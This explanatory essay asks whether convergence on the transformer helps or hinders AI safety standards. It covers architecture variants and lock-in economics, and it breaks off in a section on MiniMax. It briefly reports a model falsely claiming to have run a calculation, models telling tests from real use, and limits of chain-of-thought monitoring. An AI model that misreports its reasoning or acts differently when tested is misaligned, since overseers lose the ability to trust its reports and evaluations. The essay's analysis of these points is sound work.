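# Does convergence on a dominant AI architecture help or hinder safety standards?

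## What are a dominant architecture and a safety standard?

An AI model's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it runs, in what order, and on what inputs. It does not include the training data, the training method, or the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An architecture is dominant when most of an industry builds on it. A safety standard is an agreed specification for how to build, test or manage a product so that it does less harm.

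Suppose a regulator wants one set of tests for every advanced AI model, with the same questions, the same pass marks and perhaps the same tools for inspecting the models' internal workings. This works only if the models are alike in the ways that matter to the tests. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models use the transformer architecture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. But transformers can differ widely in training and behaviour, and models with different architectures can look the same to someone typing questions into them.

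### How a transformer produces text

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, originally for translation. A transformer language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, one solved example about France and Paris, followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?", and measured what happened to the question at each layer.

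Software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The Poland question splits into roughly one token per word.

Next, the model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, uses 12,288 numbers per token (Lee and Trott, *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*). Training tends to give words with similar meanings similar vectors, so the vector for "cat" is close to those for "kitten" and "dog". The model also adds information about each token's position in the sequence.

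At this stage the vector for "capital" is the same whether the text concerns Poland or venture finance. Attention adds the context. From the vector at each position, the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. A closer match gives a higher score. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. This moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* gives an example where this is useful: "The owl spied a squirrel. It tried to grab it with its talons." The words next to each "it" don't settle which animal is meant, but a connection back to "owl" and "squirrel"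 can. Each layer has many attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. These networks hold almost two-thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

Neither step overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the total accumulates from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If h(n) is the state at one position after layer n, then, following the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) loosely:

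h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output(n) + feed-forward output(n)

After the last layer, the model rescales h and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

Because the stream is a running total, a researcher can apply this final readout early and see which token would come out if the computation stopped at, say, layer 10. Merullo and colleagues did this at the position where the answer belongs. The readout gave nothing relevant in the early layers. At layer 18 the leading token was "Poland". The feed-forward step in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", and it stayed "Warsaw" in the later layers. Feed-forward steps cannot move information between positions, so attention must have carried "Poland" forward from the question. The feed-forward step then supplied a fact that was not in the prompt.

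In the last step, called sampling, a program picks one token according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. A setting called temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter, and the program may consider only the few most likely tokens. Because tokens are sampled, the same model can give different answers to the same question, which makes tests harder to design.

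### Chain of thought

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which become part of its input so that later tokens can build on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now train "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power to write a chain of thought before answering, with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. Human overseers can also read the chain of thought.

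An overseer who reads a model's written steps may not see all of its reasoning, because some multi-step reasoning happens only internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked one of the company's Claude models for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Between the question and the answer "Austin", they found internal activity representing Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Written steps can also be false. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no internal evidence of it.

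### Four things that can converge

People who say that AI has converged may have any of four things in mind.

- The core computation, meaning the architecture itself: tokens, attention, feed-forward steps and the residual stream.
- The training recipe. Developers commonly train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it further to be useful and to refuse certain requests. Recipes can overlap in their data as well as their methods.
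- The interface. Most systems accept text and return text, and many can also operate tools, for instance by running code or searching the web.
- The base model. Thousands of products may be adaptations of the same few trained models, weights included.

The term foundation model applies to the base model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. In their history of the field, machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share an architecture, and foundation models let them share the model itself. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, distinguish architectures from foundation models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is by their account a transformer but not a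 foundation model, because its makers trained it for one task. A variational autoencoder, a different kind of neural network, could be a foundation model without being a transformer.

Much of the confusion about convergence comes from treating the four as one. Suppose two chatbots, both transformers, fall for the same trick question. The architecture may be the cause, but the chatbots may also have learned from the same web pages or been adapted from the same base model. A new architecture would not fix a flaw that came from the data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates at least two of these causes. Its discussion of correlated failures starts with the small number of foundation models, then treats the large overlap in their training data as a factor that could make the problem worse. Researchers can also test the causes separately. The experiments in *Picking on the Same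 Person* (2022) vary shared data and shared base models in turn, to see whether each makes the same individuals more likely to get bad results from every system. Sharing data appeared to do so even without a shared base model.

The mistake can also lead people to credit the architecture for a safety test's success. A test may work on fifty transformers only because they all accept typed questions. In that case it should also work on a model with a different architecture and the same interface, so its success is not a reason to keep the transformer.

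### Evaluation, interpretability and standards

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask the model for help with a weapon, or set it a programming task and watch for cheating. Most evaluations look only at the model's inputs and outputs. Results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, a known weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

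Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation in terms that people can understand. The early readout of "Poland" and "Warsaw" is a simple example. Merullo and colleagues then took the vector that a feed-forward step had added to turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" and substituted it for the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers while the model processed a meaningless string of repeated words that included "China". "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across all the countries and territories, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and came first in 21.3% of cases. The intervention had no real effect in about 37% of cases. So the vector carries something like a general "capital of" operation, but the operation is unreliable and the model is small and old. Larger models are harder to interpret. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its method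 captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the result took a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words.

Standards turn methods like these into shared expectations. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines a standard as a commonly agreed way of doing something. Technical standards cover matters such as connectors, data formats and test procedures, while management standards cover how an organisation runs itself, including how it responds when a system fails. Most are voluntary, though governments can make technical requirements binding. A product can also become a standard in practice through widespread use, as happened with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips. Lawyers use the word in almost the opposite sense, calling "do not drive unreasonably fast" a standard and a limit of 60 miles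 per hour a rule. AI standards are closer to the speed limit. Mueller and Yoo expect model evaluation procedures to be a useful early subject for standards, and interpretability techniques to become candidates once they mature.

Standards also differ in whether they specify how to build a product (a design standard) or what the product must achieve, however its maker builds it (a performance standard). For example, a design standard for fire doors might require solid oak five centimetres thick. An inspector can check that with a tape measure, but a better door made of a new composite would fail. A performance standard might instead require the door to hold back a fire for thirty minutes. The composite door could then pass, but checking it would require a furnace and a test that resembles a real fire.

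For AI, a design standard might require developers to attach a particular monitor to a transformer's residual stream. A performance standard might cap how often a model gives dangerous instructions under a fixed set of attacks, whatever the model's architecture. But a performance standard can still favour some architectures, because the method used to measure performance may assume a design. For example, if inspectors measure deception by reading the chain of thought, the standard excludes models that reason without writing anything readable, even though it never mentions architecture.

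### The two opposing claims

One argument that convergence helps is that safety work can be reused. If every advanced model has the same components, researchers can study those components once and apply the lessons widely, and inspectors can train on one kind of system. Fishman and Hancox-Li are sceptical of most arguments for a unified approach, but they accept that researchers can now read papers from neighbouring fields and borrow their techniques, and they call these benefits "not trivial". They also raise the possibility that many people examining the same openly available models would find more of the flaws. Repairs could spread widely too, because improving a few foundation models can immediately benefit everything built on them, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. On this view, a field split among a dozen architectures would need a dozen sets of tools for studying and testing models,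 with fewer people working on each, and regulators would struggle to compare scores across models.

The argument that convergence hinders safety standards has two parts. The first is that a shared architecture spreads defects as well as repairs, so a weakness that nobody notices is present everywhere at once. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite the 2021 flaw in log4j, a piece of free software used in a vast number of other programs. The second is entrenchment. Software, skills and published results have built up around neural networks, so anyone trying a different approach starts with worse tools and less chance of reward, and the field may never learn whether the alternative was better. If the transformer turns out to be hard to understand or to align (to make behave as its developers intend), standards written around it would make it even harder to replace. Each new test, trained inspector and certified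 tool would make the existing design easier to approve than a safer one that nobody yet knows how to inspect.

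## How far has AI converged on the transformer?

Outsiders know little about the design of the strongest AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of their architectures, and outsiders can't inspect their private weights. For example, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs its layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, thinks this is likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

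Open-weight models are better evidence because their developers usually publish the weights with a configuration file that lists the layers, so anyone can check the design. But these models are an imperfect guide to closed ones, since a closed laboratory could be using a design it has never described.

### The common components

The transformer of 2017 has changed a good deal. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, which combined several improvements that other researchers had made separately, and many developers copied the combination. Most open-weight models now use some version of these components:

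- Normalisation before each step. The model rescales each vector to a standard size before attention and before the feed-forward network, which keeps the numbers stable over dozens of layers. The original transformer rescaled after each step, and deep versions were harder to train.
- Rotary positions. Rather than add position information to each token's vector, newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. The effect of position on the match between two tokens then depends only on how far apart they are, so positions 20 and 10 count the same as positions 120 and 110.
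- Gated feed-forward networks. The network computes two versions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry, so one version can turn parts of the other up or down.
- Shared keys and values. While it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in what engineers call the KV cache. Several attention heads can share one set to save memory. IBM's Granite 4.1 has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.
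- Mixture of experts. Many small feed-forward networks, the "experts", replace one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, picks 16 out of 896. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them on any one token.

The table compares four models released in 2026, using the specifications collected by Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

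| Model | Released | Total parameters | Layers that move information between tokens | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM) | April | 30 billion | 64 attention | 256 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June | 550 billion | 12 attention, 48 Mamba-2 | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | 2.8 trillion | 24 attention, 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 27 KiB |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | November | about 750 billion | 78 attention, 28 of which run twice | 93 KiB (estimate) |

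Granite is close to the standard recipe, except that it has no mixture of experts. The other three depart from it more. Even rotary positions are no longer universal, since Kimi K3 has no explicit position signal in any layer. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it is the first frontier-level model of that kind he knows of.

Attention has also changed. Raschka's gallery lists eleven models dated November 2026. All have attention layers and feed-forward networks, but only one, a research model based on Alibaba's Qwen3, uses ordinary attention over the whole text in every layer. Several of the others use sliding windows, in which most layers cover only the previous one or two thousand tokens. Others use sparse attention, in which a small extra network scores the earlier tokens and passes only the best matches, often about 2,000, to the attention step. In K3.1 Pro, its update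 of Kimi K3, Moonshot switched all 24 attention layers to sparse attention.

These changes mostly save memory and computing time. They don't alter the basic operation, in which a query looks up keys and values from particular earlier tokens. Hybrid, looped and diffusion models make larger changes.

### Hybrid models

Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts because it compares each new token with every earlier one, and its cache grows with each token. A hybrid model replaces some attention layers with layers that summarise the text so far in a state of fixed size.

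One way to build such a layer is linear attention. Ordinary attention turns the query–key matches into weights with the softmax function, so the model needs all the separate keys to compute them. Suppose we drop the softmax and use the raw matches as weights. With query q, keys k(i) and values v(i), the output is

output = Σ (q · k(i)) v(i) = [Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ] q

The bracket on the right doesn't involve the query. It is a matrix, which we can call S, and the model can build it up as it reads:

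S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

After each update, the model can discard the key and the value. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, S is a 128 × 128 matrix for each head in Kimi K3. S is the same size after ten tokens as after a million.

Adding everything into one matrix causes interference. Suppose a text says a meeting is on Tuesday, and later that it has moved to Thursday. If both statements produce the same key, S will return a blend of the two days. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces a series of designs that address this problem. DeltaNet looks up what S already returns for the key and stores only the correction, so Thursday replaces Tuesday. Gated DeltaNet also lets old contents fade. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in Kimi K3, lets different parts of the matrix fade at different rates. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention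 layers. Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers come from separate research on state-space models, but they also update a fixed-size state at each token.

Why keep any attention at all? A fixed state can hold only so much. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, derive a limit from information theory. Suppose the state holds B bits and the text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each. Once Nb is greater than B, the model must lose on average at least

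b (1 − B/(Nb))

bits of whichever fact it is later asked for. With a state of 1,000 bits and 500 facts of 8 bits each, that is 6 of the 8 bits. Better training can't get round this, though facts that follow a pattern take up less room than unrelated ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained very small models, with about a million parameters or fewer, to memorise pairs of keys and values. With 128 pairs, a model with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of its answers wrong. When they added a single attention layer that could see the whole text, the errors disappeared. The second model had more memory in total, so the comparison is not like for like, but it does show that the attention layer helps a model recall details from earlier in the text. Larger models show a similar pattern on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts. The hybrids with published results score between 84% and 95%, about the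 same as ordinary transformers, while xLSTM-7B, which has no attention layers, scores about 20%.

The fixed-size state may have an advantage of its own. Imagine following a ball under five cups through thousands of swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do the general version of this task for sequences of any length, unless it writes out intermediate steps. Some recurrent layers can, because they update a running state at every swap. (Simpler ones, including ordinary state-space layers, have the same limit as attention.)

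Hybrids are now common. In a survey of 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026, Chen and colleagues count 61 hybrids, and in the median hybrid about one layer in six uses full attention. But these figures give every design equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once, using the same weights each time. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers. It runs the first 26 once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once, for a total of 106 layer passes per token. Z.ai says this makes the network deeper without adding parameters (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

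| Model | Total parameters | Looped layers | Passes | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (research model, 2025) | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 on average in training | 132 at 32 passes |
| Ouro 2.6B (ByteDance) | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | 26.4 billion | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | about 750 billion | 28 | 2 | 106 |

Huginn is the most flexible of these. Its developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64 passes. The newer and larger models loop only two or three times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable.

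Looping reduces the number of weights but not the computation. Raschka points out that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. It also needs as large a KV cache, because the second pass produces new keys and values. The benefit seems to be in reasoning. In one set of experiments he describes, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed the number of memorised facts. In another, called SMELT, researchers matched looped and conventional models for computation per token, parameters and cache size, and estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same result.

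There is less evidence about looping at the largest scale. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with two or three trillion parameters, but the announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model (Maier 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*).

A layer number no longer identifies a single point in GLM-5.4's computation. Layer 30 runs twice on different inputs, so anyone reporting a finding about it has to specify which pass they mean. The model also does more computation between one written token and the next, which matters for overseers who rely on the chain of thought.

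### Diffusion language models

The hybrid and looped models above still write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model drafts a whole block of text and revises it. DiffusionGemma, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, introduced for Google as an experimental model, has 25.2 billion parameters and works on blocks of 256 tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure:

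1. Fill the block with random tokens.
2. Run the model once to predict the right token for all 256 positions together. Within the block, attention runs in both directions, so early positions can draw on later ones.
3. Keep the predictions with the least uncertainty and replace the rest with new random tokens.
4. Repeat until the predictions are confident and stop changing. This takes about 12 passes on average, with a maximum of 48.
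5. Freeze the block, add it to the context and start on the next one.

In the report's simplified two-word example, the text begins as "blue moon", becomes "dark cloud" and ends as "red sunset". A model that writes from left to right can't revise like this, because each token is final as soon as it appears. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), DiffusionGemma passes a matrix of numbers from each step to the next along with the draft, so the drafts are not a complete record of what carries over.

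Google made DiffusionGemma by converting Gemma 4, an ordinary mixture-of-experts transformer, with less than a tenth of the training tokens that Gemma 4 had needed. DiffusionGemma is fast, generating about 1,500 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, but its answers are somewhat worse than Gemma 4's. The converted weights still work in the old architecture, where they generate text one token at a time and score between the original Gemma 4 and the diffusion mode. So two systems can have almost the same layers, and even the same weights, and still produce text in very different ways.

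### Systems outside language

Convergence is less complete outside language. Besides AlphaFold, some image generators are now transformers rather than convolutional networks. But GraphCast, a weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a map of the globe. Language models have also taken over some work that used to need separate systems. For example, Kimi K3 accepts images and video as well as text.

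### Is the transformer a dominant design?

In the study of industrial innovation, a dominant design is a product design that most of an industry adopts, after which companies compete to improve it rather than replace it. There is a good case that the transformer is the dominant design, at least for language models. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* classifies every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. The alternatives look more like modifications than rivals. Kimi Delta Attention replaces an attention layer in an otherwise familiar stack, a looped transformer reuses its layers, and DiffusionGemma started out as a finished transformer.

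The argument against convergence is that the label "transformer" now covers too many different designs. Kimi K3 counts as a transformer, but its developers replaced about three quarters of its attention layers with a mechanism that keeps no record of individual tokens. Developers haven't settled on a single replacement. Chen and colleagues find at least sixteen different mechanisms for compressing what a model has read.

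They conjecture that the industry is converging on something broader than the transformer, which is any design that combines a fixed-size state with a growing store that the model can search. They accept that the same trend would appear if companies were only trying to save memory. This convergence hasn't happened yet. Eight of the eleven November models in Raschka's gallery, including GLM-5.4, have no recurrent layers.

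On balance, the transformer is a dominant design for language models if "transformer" means the general plan of a stack of layers that add to a running total, with feed-forward networks throughout and attention in at least some layers. The parts of a dominant design can change, as when fuel injection replaced the carburettor in petrol cars. The industry has not converged on using full attention in every layer or on running each layer only once, and some experimental models do not write from left to right.

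A safety standard could depend on any of these details. If a standard required developers to record which earlier tokens each layer attends to, they would have nothing to record for 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. If it used the number of layers to measure how much a model can compute before writing a token, the figure for GLM-5.4 would be 78, although the model performs 106 layer computations.

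## Can an industry get stuck with a worse design, and is AI stuck?

A standard written around attention layers would do little harm if developers could drop attention whenever they found something better. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how easily industries switch to better designs. Some think a technology can stay dominant mainly because it was adopted early, while others think companies and customers will abandon a bad design once they know of a better one.

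### How one design comes to dominate

*A Dynamic Model of Process and Product Innovation* (Utterback and Abernathy, 1975) describes how innovation changes as an industry ages. At first, companies compete by changing the product. Nobody is sure what customers want, so designs vary a lot, and factories use general-purpose machines that can handle frequent changes. Once most companies make a similar product, they put more effort into making it cheaply. They buy specialised machines, which cut costs but make the product harder to change, because a new design would need new machines.

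Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, studied the cement, glass and minicomputer industries and found that the pattern can repeat. A technical breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", when versions of the new technology compete with each other and with the old technology. The era ends when one version takes more than half of new sales and keeps that share for several years. Small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. The version that became standard was not the most advanced one at the time, and it was usually not the original breakthrough.

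Language models fit this account fairly well. Several kinds of transformer competed after 2017, including some that process text in both directions, before most developers settled on models that generate it from left to right. Most changes since then have aimed at lower costs, as Utterback and Abernathy would expect.

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. If many companies bought such chips, they would have to write them off to switch to another architecture. But most models still run on GPUs and similar chips, which can run any architecture, though they are fastest on those that consist mainly of large matrix multiplications.

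### Arthur's model of increasing returns

A dominant design is not necessarily a bad one, but Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that it can be, even if everyone chooses sensibly. His model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. For example, engineers improved supersonic aircraft quickly once they had experience of flying them. Hydroelectric power tends to become less valuable as more of it is built, because builders use up the best dam sites first.

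Arthur's 1989 article on the same subject has a numerical example. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 for every ten.

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
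| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A. This raises A's payoff and leaves B's at 4, so every later adopter, comparing only the current payoffs, chooses A too. If they had all chosen B, the hundred-and-first adopter would get 34 instead of 20.

Chance plays no part in this example, since A wins every time. Arthur's main model brings it in by having two types of adopter, R and S, who arrive in random order and in equal numbers. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

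| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a(R) + r·n(A) | b(R) + r·n(B) |
| S | a(S) + s·n(A) | b(S) + s·n(B) |

R naturally prefers A, so a(R) is greater than b(R). S naturally prefers B, so b(S) is greater than a(S). The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds. R gives up A when B pays more, which happens when

n(B) − n(A) > (a(R) − b(R)) / r

and S gives up B when

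n(A) − n(B) > (b(S) − a(S)) / s

Suppose R gets 3 more from A, S gets 2 more from B, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff for both types. Then R chooses A until B is more than 30 adopters ahead, and S chooses B until A is more than 20 ahead. Until the lead crosses one of these limits, each arrival is equally likely to move it up or down by one. Once it crosses a limit, as it eventually will, both types choose the same technology, and its lead can only grow. With these numbers, A wins about 60% of the time, because B needs a larger lead to win over R than A needs to win over S. Even someone who knew all the payoffs couldn't say in advance which technology would win.

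Once a technology's lead passes a certain point, a small subsidy for its rival has no effect, because the next adopter still gains more from choosing the leader. A large enough subsidy can tip the whole market to the rival.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Adopters can't wait to see what others do, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price to attract users. The benefits of adoption must also keep growing. If they level off, Arthur notes, the two technologies can share the market. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits the 1989 article with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Economists have debated whether those conditions fail in practice, mostly by arguing over a few famous cases.

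### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes developed the QWERTY layout in the 1870s to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, repeated a claim that typists who switched to Dvorak's layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists could use them. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early and on the wrong system.

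Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. One of the main studies in its favour came from the US Navy during the Second World War, and Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved. A trial for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s found no good reason to retrain typists. If Dvorak's layout is not much better than QWERTY, then QWERTY's survival is at most a minor market failure.

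In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided claims about path dependence into three degrees:

- First degree: an early choice persists, but it does no harm. A country that drives on the left is committed to the left, and would be no better off on the right.
- Second degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
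- Third degree: the choice is worse, people knew or could have found out, and there was a feasible way to get the better outcome, but they didn't take it.

Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing example of it in a market. They accept that the first two degrees are common, but think economists often use them to make the third sound plausible.

Their argument is that a known mistake is a chance to make money. In Arthur's example, suppose that someone owns technology B and knows the whole table. For simplicity, let the payoff go up in steps after every ten adopters. The owner has to make up the difference between 4 and 10 for the first ten adopters and between 7 and 10 for the next ten, which costs 90. After that, B pays at least as much as an unused A. With 100 adopters the total payoff is 1,750 under B and 1,450 under A, so the owner has spent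 90 to create an extra 300, and can charge later adopters for some of it. (Liebowitz and Margolis give B's total as 2,090, but this counts eleven groups of ten adopters.)

The longer the owner of B waits, the more it costs to make B competitive. If 100 people have already adopted A, the next one gets 20 from it. The owner of B must then subsidize six groups of ten adopters, at a cost of 510, before B can compete. The switch might still be worth it if enough new adopters are coming, but someone has to be willing to lose much more money first.

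A technology's owner can overcome a rival's head start, as happened with video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975. The rival VHS format reached the United States in the summer of 1977, with bigger cassettes that could record for longer. Within months it was outselling Betamax, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Arthur had offered this as a possible case of a better format losing. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the formats were very similar apart from recording time, and customers chose VHS because it could record a whole film or football game.

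Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, adds that companies can make rival products work together, so that customers get the benefits of a large network without all having to buy the same thing. In AI, chatbot users don't need the same architecture as their friends, and a business that sends text to a model and gets text back can often switch to a different architecture without noticing a difference. If AI is locked in, the main reason must be developers' investment in chips, software and skills.

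### What would count as evidence?

The transformer is a case of harmful lock-in only if an alternative performs better for the same cost, at the scale at which companies would use it, and the advantage exceeds the cost of rebuilding the software and retraining the engineers. Developers must also have known this, or been able to find out, and stayed with the transformer anyway. Evidence that the transformer had a lucky start, or that switching is expensive, isn't enough to show harmful lock-in.

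One difficulty is that nobody has spent as much on the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the same problem with electric cars. A century of investment in batteries might have made electric cars better than petrol cars much earlier, but nobody can observe that history. They call this hypothetical path dependence and say no evidence could prove or disprove it.

AI researchers are in a somewhat better position than historians of the car, because they can train two architectures on the same data with the same amount of computation, repeat this at several sizes, and see whether the performance gap grows or shrinks. These experiments can show whether developers are ignoring something that already works, but not what ten years of work on a neglected idea would produce.

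### How much did the transformer win on merit?

Before the transformer, most language systems were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a running state. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, compared the two on English-to-German translation. Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A small transformer scored 27.3 and used an estimated one-seventh or so of the computation to train.

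Part of this advantage may have come from fuller use of the chips. A recurrent network of that period had to process tokens one at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The 2017 estimate multiplied training time by the number and speed of the chips, so it counted idle capacity as computation.

Later experiments suggest that the transformer also makes better use of each operation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, predicted tokens near the beginning of a text about as well as transformers did, but fell behind later in the text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of model, trained at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with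 the amount of computation. It accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed most of it to the move from LSTMs to transformers. The exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from small experiments, but such a large gap is hard to explain as an accident of timing.

But newer rivals to the transformer do better than the LSTM. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The models without attention were worse than the transformer at tasks that involve copying or recalling parts of the text. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. By 2024, then, there was good evidence that full attention in every layer was not the best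 design, at least for models of moderate size.

For images, however, Fishman and Hancox-Li pointed out in 2022 that convolutional networks, the previous standard, could compete with transformers once researchers gave them the same engineering improvements. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues found that a convolutional network performed about as well as published transformers with similar computing budgets. If the two are equally good, the shift to transformers in vision looks like first-degree path dependence, at least in terms of accuracy.

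### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2021) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than other ideas. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for them to see what it could do. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processors and four GPUs, chips originally developed for video games.

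The transformer was lucky in the same way, because GPUs were already very good at the large matrix multiplications it needs. In 2022 Nvidia added a "Transformer Engine" to its chips, which speeds up calculations by using low-precision numbers. Programmers also wrote faster attention software, such as FlashAttention, which avoids moving large tables of numbers in and out of a chip's main memory. A new architecture starts without such software, so a speed test may compare its first implementation with a transformer that has been optimised for years.

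Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, lost some flexibility when its developers adapted it to GPUs. The original version let different parts of its running state fade at different rates, which kept GPUs from using their fast matrix units for much of the work. For Mamba-2, Dao and Gu (2024) gave each head a single fading rate. That let them rewrite the computation as matrix multiplications, and the core layer ran two to eight times faster.

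But Kimi Delta Attention brought the separate rates back, and Moonshot found a way to run it efficiently on GPUs. Most of the leading alternatives to attention now consist largely of matrix multiplications. The hardware lottery therefore seems a weak reason to keep attention in particular, but a stronger reason to keep using large neural networks of some kind. An approach that needed irregular memory access or many small sequential steps would still be at a serious disadvantage.

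### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax's large models from early 2025 were hybrids, with full attention in only one of every eight layers. In October 2025 it released M2, which used full attention in every layer, and published an explanation of the change that describes what switching is like in practice.

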